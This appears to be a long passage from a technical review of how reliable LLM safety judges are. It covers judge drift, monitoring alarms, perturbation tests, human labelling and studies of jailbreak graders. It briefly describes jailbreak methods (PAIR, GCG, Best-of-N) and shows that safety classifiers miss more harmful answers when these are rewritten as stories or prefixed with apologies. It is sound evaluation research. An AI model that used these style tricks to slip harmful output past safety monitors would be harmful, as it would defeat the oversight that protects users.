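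The researchers also had both GPT versions grade 220 proposals from the pool, where the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the versions disagreed on 33% of pass/fail decisions. The anchors had revealed the problem but understated it by more than half. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 6 disagreements in 48 anchors give a 95% interval of about 6% to 25%. More likely, fewer anchors lay near the pass mark because half were deliberately sound or flawed. A team can use a constructed anchor set to detect a change, but it needs a random sample of ordinary outputs to estimate how many decisions the change will affect.

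Calibrating on the anchors reduced disagreement between decisions in the pool from 33% to 19%. The second question, which the researchers left out of the blind test, would have given a stronger warning. On the anchors, the rank correlation between single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs of each version. By the published rule, the team should have rescored the old items instead of calibrating. The same is true of Qwen, which suggests that a simple correction will rarely be enough when individual decisions or rankings matter.

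The right number of anchors depends on the smallest shift that would matter. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 were enough for judges that still worked, as long as the set always included both sound and flawed items. In the essay audit, regrading 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift required regrading about 100.

### Finding out whether the system or the judge changed

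The problem is harder for a company monitoring a live product, because new answers arrive constantly and both the product and the judge may change without warning. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines two alarms to distinguish product changes from judge changes.

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 answers that people have already rated. The judge grades them, and the company records the average gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones.
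2. During monitoring, a cheap judge grades every new answer and a stronger judge grades a sample of 30%. A *quality alarm* goes off if the evidence shows that scores have fallen.
3. After every fifth new answer, the strong judge also regrades one of the 200 anchors, chosen at random. An *anchor alarm* goes off if the gap to the human ratings has moved in either direction.
4. If only the quality alarm goes off, the verdict is that the system changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the quality alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.

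The method works because the anchors' text and human ratings are fixed. Changes to the product cannot affect them, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap.

The anchor alarm has to remain reliable even though the company checks it after every new grade. A common practice is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiment, this practice set off the alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

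Li's alarm instead keeps a running total that works like a gambler's account. The account that bets on a more lenient judge starts at 1, and each regraded anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (current gap − original average gap)

The stake λ depends only on earlier results, and a cap keeps the account from going below zero. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. If the judge has become more lenient, the account tends to grow.

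By Ville's inequality, a fair account starting at 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Li tracks five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and bets in both directions on each, using ten accounts in total. If the alarm goes off when any account reaches 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often someone checks.

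If only the product changes, the method therefore has at most a 10% chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge. If nothing changes, the chance that either alarm ever goes off is at most 20%, because the quality alarm has a separate 10% limit on false alarms. The paper's conclusion claims a similar limit on the chance of attributing a judge change to the product, but its proofs do not establish one. Whether that error occurs depends on which alarm goes off first. With 50 anchors and one regrade every 20 answers, the method attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product. With 200 anchors and a regrade every five answers, it attributed none to the product.

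Li also tested a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised ratings by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the larger anchor budget, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. On the chatbot answers, detection typically took about 500 new answers, so the company would have relied on the changed judge in the meantime. With the smaller budget, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

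The quality alarm could not have caught this change, because it responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A safety monitor that alerts staff only when flags for harmful outputs increase would also miss a judge becoming more lenient. The flags would decrease, the product would appear safer, and only the anchors could show that the judge caused the drop.

The method is also less sensitive to a judge that has changed only on one topic, such as questions about code, because it pools anchors from all topics. If the product and the judge change together, the method reports only the judge's change, and the company has to re-establish its reference before it can assess the product. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything.

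### Changed grading prompts

Editing the grading prompt also changes the grader, even if the model stays the same. Li kept the judge model but instructed it to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade in borderline cases. Average helpfulness ratings fell by 0.15, and overall ratings of summaries by 0.23, two to three times the largest shift caused by changing the model. With a wait of 300 answers between the alarms, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

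Rewording a judge's prompt can change its scores even when the meaning stays the same. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt for the collapsed Mistral judge, its scores regained part of their spread, while the same paraphrase barely affected the previous version. The new Mistral judge did not collapse on code review, which used a different prompt. A team therefore has to repeat the anchor test for each prompt and each kind of task.

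Rewriting a safety policy can instead change a judge's verdicts too little. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges two altered definitions of an unsafe request in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. One definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a safety topic unsafe, even a neutral question. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Removing the original definition from the prompt hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests they were mostly applying standards learned in training.

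The judges appear to have understood the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort outputs into categories 1 and 2, using the same rules but without mentioning safety, they followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. A team that revises its policy should therefore include anchors whose correct verdict has changed. Otherwise, stable verdicts could mean either that the new prompt works as intended or that the judge is not following it.

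### Pinned versions and retired models

*Pinning* a judge means requesting one exact version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. This prevents many unnoticed changes, but a provider can still alter the software and hardware that run a pinned model. For that reason, Zhang and Yang treat their GPT and DeepSeek results as descriptive. A downloaded model with a recorded revision gives a stronger guarantee, as long as the team also keeps the prompt, settings and verdict-parsing code unchanged.

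Providers also retire models. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli had each judge regrade 12 fixed essays at intervals. Partway through, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 because the provider had classed it as a legacy model, and all 12 requests to it failed in the next round. Sonnet 4 had graded all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones. A team can't compare a retired judge with its successor on new outputs, so both need to grade the same outputs while they are available.

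A team can correct a grader's average score if enough of the outputs also have human scores. Sunkavalli simulated scoring the same essays with Sonnet 4.5 and then 4.6, and corrected each version's average using 100 essays with human scores. The correction reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulations.

Individual pass/fail decisions are harder to correct than average scores. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected Nova Lite judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its average score reduced wrongful fails to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones. When a threshold matters, as in a release decision, it is safer to regrade the earlier model's stored outputs with the new judge. If the team did not store them, it has to start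 a new series of scores.

Switching to a judge from another model family usually changes scores more than upgrading within the same family does. Across the six judges Zhang and Yang compared, switching families changed 40% to 77% of the top proposals, while upgrades within a family changed 34% to 52%.

### When a frozen grader goes stale

A judge that never changes can still become less accurate, because language, threats and the tested models change. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. The prompts were worded so that their safety would be unclear to a reader who didn't know the new term. Without an explanation, the best judges reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of only about 0.67. Adding a short explanation to the prompt raised F1 by 0.06 on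 average, though GPT-OSS gained 0.09 and Qwen3 got slightly worse. A glossary of new terms can therefore keep some judges useful for longer, but adding one changes the grader.

Newer models' answers can also be harder to grade. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones. Part of that drop could be because strong models make subtler mistakes. But retraining on the newer answers consistently improved accuracy on them, so outdated training data also contributed. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the older answers and sometimes gained. The study did not test safety judgments, where the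 size of the effect could differ.

A fixed anchor set cannot reveal this kind of decline, because a pinned judge will keep giving the old anchors the same grades while it misses more and more of the new attacks. In the invented jailbreak test, the judge would fail to flag harmful answers that use unfamiliar slang, and the success rate would fall even though neither the judge nor the model's safety had changed. The human labels can also become outdated if the team's idea of what counts as harmful shifts, and Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. A team therefore needs the old anchors to detect changes in the judge, and a batch of recent, human-labelled outputs in each round to detect when an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new outputs.

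## Small controlled edits to the text being graded

Regrading identical text shows whether a judge repeats itself, but not which features of the text it responds to. To find out, a team can make a small, known edit to a stored answer and grade it again. In a *consistency test*, the edit preserves the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. In a *discriminative test*, the edit changes the meaning in a way that matters, so the verdict should change. (Planting a fault in scoring code applies the same idea to the harness.)

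In an invented example, a user asks how much paracetamol is safe. The team makes two edited copies of the model's answer and gives all three texts to two bad graders. One grader always returns "safe", and the other returns "safe" only if the text contains the words "should not".

| Text | Correct verdict | Always "safe" | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Adults should not take more than 4 grams a day." | Safe | Safe | Safe |
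| Same meaning: "Four grams a day is the most an adult should take." | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Changed meaning: "Adults can safely take more than 4 grams a day." | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The grader that always returns "safe" would pass any consistency test, but it misses the dangerous answer. The phrase search catches that answer but also rejects a harmless rewording. To detect both faults, a team needs to test whether a grader catches dangerous answers and whether its verdict stays the same after a harmless rewording.

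Real graders can move towards the first of these failures. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models, which screen text for harm, to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. Training them towards the average score often produced the fewest changed verdicts, but only by pushing scores towards "safe". Accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark fell by about 1%.

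As with a change of grader, the team should take the share of verdicts that change after an edit and subtract the share that change when the same text is graded again. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) calls the remainder the *excess*.

### How RAND's harness writes and checks its edits

RAND released an open-source tool for such tests in February 2026, and Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, reported the first results in March. The tool takes a benchmark's answers and a judge with its rubric, and generates these tests:

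| Test | Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Makes the answer clearly break the rubric, or reverses its correct label | Verdict changes |
| Formatting (three tests) | Changes blank lines, spaces within lines or indentation | Verdict stays |
| Paraphrase | Changes wording and sentence structure | Verdict stays |
| Length (two tests) | Expands or compresses the answer | Verdict stays |
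| Repeat | None | Verdict stays |
| Scale | Writes new answers aimed at each point on a scale | Score matches the target |

For agents, the tool edits the record of a whole task. One model plans which messages to change, another rewrites them one at a time, and a third summarises the conversation so that later edits fit earlier ones. The edits either introduce a rubric violation or bring the agent's behaviour closer to what the rubric requires.

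In the published experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits to ordinary answers and Gemini 3 Pro checked that they had the intended label. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini did the checking, so it sometimes approved its own edits. Human reviewers then accepted the edits to ordinary answers unchanged, but had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records with inserted violations. GPT-4o wrote the edits to the agent records, and Dev and colleagues mainly blame its safety guardrails for the errors.

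### Results by judge and task

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful requests, and AgentHarm covers harmful multi-step tasks. PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the target label.

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
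|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |

No judge was reliable on every test. Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest and had the best or joint best average on the three safety benchmarks, but its HarmBench results ranged from 38% to 93% depending on the test. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 inserted violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 corrected records.

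The averages for each kind of edit show why consistency is not enough:

| Average of the four judges | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat (no edit) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Formatting | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

On FORTRESS, the judges did fairly well when only the formatting changed, but they gave the intended verdict on only half of the label flips.

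Dev and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does. They score each verdict against a target label, so a judge that makes the same mistake before and after an edit fails the test despite being consistent. On PERSUADE, verdicts matched the target only 38% of the time even for unedited copies, so the low formatting scores there probably reflect ordinary disagreement about grades. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered scores more than formatting did. Each test also used only around ten answers. If a judge gets 7 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%.

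### Matching the edits to the grader

Whether an edit should change the score depends on what the grader measures. Formatting should not affect a score for factual faithfulness, but it may affect a score for professionalism. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 read each grader's instructions and devise edits for that grader. A panel of LLMs then checked whether each planned edit suited the grader's purpose, whether the edited text contained it, and whether the expected result held for that text. Across five graders, this produced 108 suitable kinds of edit, compared with 7 from RAND's harness. The method also found weaknesses in the toxicity and professionalism graders, where RAND's harness found none.

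Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 judge models by their results on each harness's faithfulness tests. The rank correlation with the models' performance on human-labelled data was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for RAND's harness. This suggests that tailored edits better identify accurate judges, although the comparison comes from SANE's developers and covers one criterion. The tailored tests can still be too easy. One test adds a belittling remark and requires only that the toxicity score not fall, so a judge that ignores the remark passes.

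### Style and wording in safety judging

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style affects four open safety judges. The researchers took 100 answers, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three people, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched almost perfectly (agreement of 0.99 to 1.0). The table shows the share of harmful answers each judge missed.

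| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original style and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, which raised its false negative rate by 24 percentage points. Its accuracy fell by only 8 points because it also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful answers when they were stories, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18% of harmless answers. Each harmful answer changes the false negative rate by 2 percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little.

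*Safer or Luckier?* tested 11 judges that compare two answers and choose the safer one. Its 2,303 pairs of answers covered subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In the *tie test*, a judge compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology or was reworded to be longer, and the correct verdict was a tie. In the *win-rate test*, the researchers altered all the answers from one of two competing models and measured how much more often that model won. Positive numbers in the table mean the judge favoured the altered answers.

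| Judge | Apology: tie test | Apology: win rate | Longer wording: tie test | Longer wording: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

Adding an apology shifted the win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Longer wording never shifted it by more than 2 points, contrary to the common belief that judges favour long answers. Earlier studies may have found that judges prefer length because the longer answers contained more information. The apology result is not purely about tone, because the added sentence also made a claim about how the model was responding.

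Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently less sensitive to such wording. If most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set begin with an apology, a judge can match the labels well by rewarding apologies. Combining three judges with partly opposing biases reduced the effects, but the combination was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers.

### Tests of newer judges

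Researchers have run similar tests on newer safety judges, though mostly on small and mid-sized models. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed commentary around 600 replies and left the replies unchanged. Commentary that altered only the tone changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of those from the other LLM judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more verdicts than it did on repeated grading. Zhou and colleagues call the tone effects suggestive, because none of the increases in error was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

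The effect of these edits also depended on the grading prompt. One addition that affected only tone changed 4.8% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts under a general prompt, but none under a shorter prompt that asked only about specific, actionable harm.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested six judges on ten rewritten versions of each of 300 answers about matters such as finance and hiring. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts agreed across versions 98.9% of the time. But it called nearly everything safe, so its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 had lower raw agreement (84.8%) but a much higher alpha (0.65).

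Lukassen and colleagues tested more recent models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but had them grade the general quality of answers rather than safety. These LLM judges were less biased than eight decision models, such as Jev, which return probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one general benchmark, but warns against extending that result to other tasks.

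Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on safety tasks, among others. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts after edits that added no new information, such as random characters in the instructions. Those tests did not restyle the answers, so they don't show how the models would respond to tone.

### When an edit changes the meaning by accident

If 5% of supposedly neutral edits change the meaning, a perfect judge will appear inconsistent 5% of the time. That would hide an effect as small as the 2% Zhou and colleagues measured, which is why it is so useful to design the test so that the reply stays unchanged.

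Most studies rely on a language model to write the edits, and some use the same model to check them. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model for both. In a separate test of similar sentences, the model's precision was just over 90%, so up to a tenth of the paraphrases it kept may have had a different meaning. In the Canadian study, some rewrites made an answer more confident or more cautious. One of the study's criteria was whether an answer gave enough warnings, so a judge could have been right to change its verdict on that criterion. The researchers did not have people check the rewrites thoroughly.

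Human checking is slower but makes the results easier to interpret. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) edited the judge's written policy instead of the answers, and had three people certify that each equivalent version kept features such as its scope and exceptions. For the smaller judges, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when the same judgment was repeated. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no increase over its repeat rate. The study also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one to detect judges that ignored the policy.

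Models may also refuse to write or edit harmful text, so the most serious material can be the hardest to test. In the Canadian study, the answers to violent requests were mostly refusals and standard disclaimers, and the researchers did not paraphrase them.

Even flawless edits cannot show that a judge is correct, because the judge may make the same mistake on every paraphrase. Discriminative tests cover only the changes somebody thought to make, and a clear violation written for a test may be easier to spot than subtle harm in a real answer. A team still needs human labels on both ordinary outputs and adversarial ones, where judges make additional errors.

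### Comparing models that differ in tone

Sensitivity to style matters most when a team compares two models that are equally harmful but write differently. The error rates that Eiras and colleagues published for the HarmBench classifier imply that it flagged 55 of the 100 original answers (44 harmful and 11 harmless), but only 39 when the same answers were rewritten as stories (32 harmful and 7 harmless). If one model had written the originals and another the stories, the second model's attack success rate would have looked 16 points lower, although people judged about half of the answers harmful in both styles.

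Because the judge's error rate depends on the style of the answer, its scores don't support the claim that one model is safer than another, even when the same judge grades both. The claim that new training made a model safer can fail in the same way, if the training mainly taught the model to apologise or to write more formally. Collecting more answers only makes an incorrect difference between the scores look more certain.

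To check such a comparison, the team can rewrite a sample of each model's answers in the other model's style, have people confirm that the harmful content is unchanged, and grade both versions. If the gap between the models shrinks or disappears when their styles match, the judge was responding at least partly to tone. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing, alongside the safety score, the share of verdicts that change after restyling, so readers can see whether a difference between two models is larger than the effect of style.

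## Comparing graders with human labels

To find out how often a judge is right, a team needs human verdicts on some of the outputs it graded. In the invented jailbreak test, experts read all 200 answers. With 10,000 answers, the team could label only a few hundred, and the ones it chose would determine which error rates it could estimate.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Labelling only the flagged answers takes little work because there are few of them. It gives the judge's precision but doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 600 of the 10,000 answers. To estimate the misses too, the team has experts label 300 flagged answers and 300 unflagged ones, both drawn at random.

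| Group | Answers in group | Labelled | Labelled harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,400 | 300 | 10 | 313 |

Scaling each sample up to its group gives about 513 harmful answers. The judge flagged 200 of them, so its sensitivity is about 39%. A team that pooled the 600 labels without scaling would find that the judge had flagged 100 of 110 harmful answers and report a sensitivity of 91%.

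The estimate of missed answers is based on only ten labels. The 95% interval for the harmful share of the unflagged group runs from 1.8% to 6.0%, or roughly 170 to 570 answers, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Further labels should therefore go mostly to unflagged answers. The team can also sample more heavily from answers that only a second judge flagged, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the answer accordingly.

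The raters should not see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, and its labelling form showed raters the judge's verdict. The paper warns that this biases raters towards agreeing with the judge, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Why raters disagree and how many are needed

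Some disagreement between graders and human labels comes from differences in their scoring rules. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled an answer harmful if the model was trying to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not work. The StrongREJECT grader scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so it can give a low score to a willing but vague answer that those raters would label harmful. Raters also differ in strictness and in what they find offensive, and better instructions can't remove all of those differences.

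Most studies label each answer by majority vote, so an answer that all five raters call harmful gets the same label as one that only three do. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined what this approach loses. They asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item.

A simulator built from five sets of human ratings tests whether a benchmark with a given number of items and raters would detect a difference between two models, A and B. For each item, the simulator draws a probability for every possible label, such as a 70% chance of "toxic" and a 30% chance of "not toxic". The simulated human raters and model A draw their labels from those probabilities. Model B draws from the same probabilities mixed with noise, so it is worse than A by construction.

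The table shows results with 30% noise. Each cell gives the smallest budget tested that detected the difference, followed by the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at that budget. *Total variation* compares the full spread of labels instead of the majority label.

| Ratings of | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters |
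| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater | 500 ratings, 80 raters |
| Offensive content | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 ratings, 1 rater | 250 ratings, 40 raters |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 ratings, 100 raters | 250 ratings, 240 raters |

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. This advice fits benchmarks that measure the range of human opinion. For majority-vote accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and Korn and Welty also recommend using more items in that case.

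Using so many raters per item is hard in practice. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers about eight comments, far too few to represent the topics in a safety benchmark. The simulator doesn't capture this problem because it draws all items from the same distribution. Pandita and colleagues had no funding to test the recommendations by collecting new ratings. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also modelled the habits of individual raters and found that significant results then required larger rating budgets.

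Checking a judge that returns "harmful" or "harmless" is closer to the majority-vote case, so a team should usually label more answers before adding raters. Rare harm makes an exception worthwhile. If a single rater wrongly calls 3% of harmless answers harmful, the 300 unflagged answers in the example will produce about nine false "harmful" labels alongside the ten real ones, and the judge will appear to miss almost twice as much as it does. Second and third raters should therefore check every "harmful" label in that group. They should also check a random sample of the "harmless" labels, since a rater can make mistakes in that direction too. (Some answers will remain undecidable and need separate reporting.)

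### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026 that the machine-learning conference ICML later accepted, is the largest human check of safety judges on jailbreak outputs described here. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked four downloadable models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

- *Direct prompting* sends the plain request repeatedly.
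- *PAIR* has a second model keep rewording the request.
- *GCG* adds a string of characters that it has optimised to make the model comply.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the optimisation.
- *Best-of-N* makes random changes to the spelling and tries up to 10,000 times.

People rated the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labelers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' verdicts and agreed with 95%.

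They then compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with these labels. For the main test they selected 2,746 outputs so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, which means random guessing would be right half the time. Three of the judges had reported overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

Accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the topic, and these factors interacted. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the outputs from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, and accuracy varied widely among the 100 requests. A judge's error rates on one attack or model are therefore poor evidence of its error rates on another.

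Changing the threshold for a flag did not solve the problem, because JailJudge's scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE to 64% for GCG, compared with 50% for random scores.

These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because researchers usually count a success if the judge flags any output. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false flag is 63% after 1,000 harmless outputs, and a false flag is almost certain after 10,000. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

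Multiplying the published rate by the grader's precision removes false alarms but does not add back missed cases, so it can only lower the rate. In the invented jailbreak test, it would reduce the published 6% to 2%, although the experts found harm in 5% of answers.

### Whether the judges really do no better than a coin flip

The 6,642 outputs were not a random sample, because the researchers first ran StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge on everything and labelled only the outputs it flagged. This saved money, since most attempts produce obvious refusals, but it also removed the easy cases that other judges would get right.

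Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are plain refusals, which it correctly calls harmless. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, half of which are harmful, and the judge grades 50 of those 100 correctly. Its accuracy is 95% on the whole set but 50% on the flagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* estimates the accuracy on flagged outputs.

The selection also pushes the accuracy of judges similar to StrongREJECT towards 50%. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every output in the balanced set, so it would be right about only the harmful half and score exactly 50%, even if it made very few mistakes on ordinary outputs. JailJudge's scores also ranked outputs poorly, which is better evidence of a real problem, but that result too applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged.

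Leaving out the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag could also make the other judges look better than they are. If StrongREJECT overlooked a kind of subtle harm, the data contain no examples of it, and the other judges may miss it too. The study therefore cannot establish any judge's sensitivity or specificity on a full jailbreak test. It does support the narrower claim that these four judges are poor at confirming another judge's flags.

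StrongREJECT's precision is uncertain because the preprint's counts and percentages don't match. It describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The precision was 22% if the percentages were swapped and 78% if the counts were. The preprint also says that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises, which favours 22%. The abstract on ICML's website gives only the total, so neither figure is safe to quote as the judge's precision.

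The researchers also propose an easier benchmark, ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests whose outputs the judges graded most accurately. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on those requests. Some of that gain would appear even if the differences between requests were pure chance, because the researchers chose the best 41 of 100 after seeing the results. Removing requests that are hard to judge also changes what the score covers, so a model could do well on the remaining requests and still produce subtle propaganda.

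### What agreement in a panel of judges can show

Many teams use several judges and take the majority verdict. As with repeated gradings by one judge, this can correct mistakes that a minority of judges make, but not mistakes that most of them share.

To test whether agreement was a sign of accuracy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave each output a *concordance score*:

concordance = 1 − H(p)

Here p is the share of judges that flagged the output and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes are split. The score is 1 if all four judges agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels.

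The judges also tended to be wrong about the same outputs. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time in the three reported cases, well below its overall accuracy. Mistakes in the human labels could explain part of this, since accurate judges would all appear wrong about a mislabelled output. Disagreement in the label review was about 5%, so this effect is probably not negligible.

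Choosing judges from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It also cites evidence that mixed panels of smaller judges can reduce bias, so the benefit of mixing judges has to be measured for each panel.

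*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how shared errors distort scores when one model's answers to multiple-choice questions serve as the answer key for grading other models. When the judge and the model it was grading chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Each judge therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

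A panel can still make a score more reliable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured reliability with a coefficient that is 1 when results don't depend on the choice of judges or items. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, a single judge couldn't get above 0.79 no matter how many items it graded, but two judges could reach 0.80 with 30 items. On MT-Bench, the single-judge limit was 0.60, and reaching 0.80 with 30 items took 25 judges. A high coefficient means that another panel would probably give similar scores, but the scores could all be wrong in the same direction.

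### A judge that ranks outputs well but scores them too high

A judge may rank outputs in roughly the right order without giving them the right scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities in language models, provides an example from chemical and biological safety. Its main test covers 12 commercial models. GPT-4o mini gives each model two scores from 0 to 100: a *defense* score for resisting a five-round attempt to extract dangerous information, and a *harm* score for how usable its answers are when it complies.

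Three experts independently scored 50 defense conversations and 50 harmful answers without seeing the model's name or the judge's score.

| | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Average judge score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |
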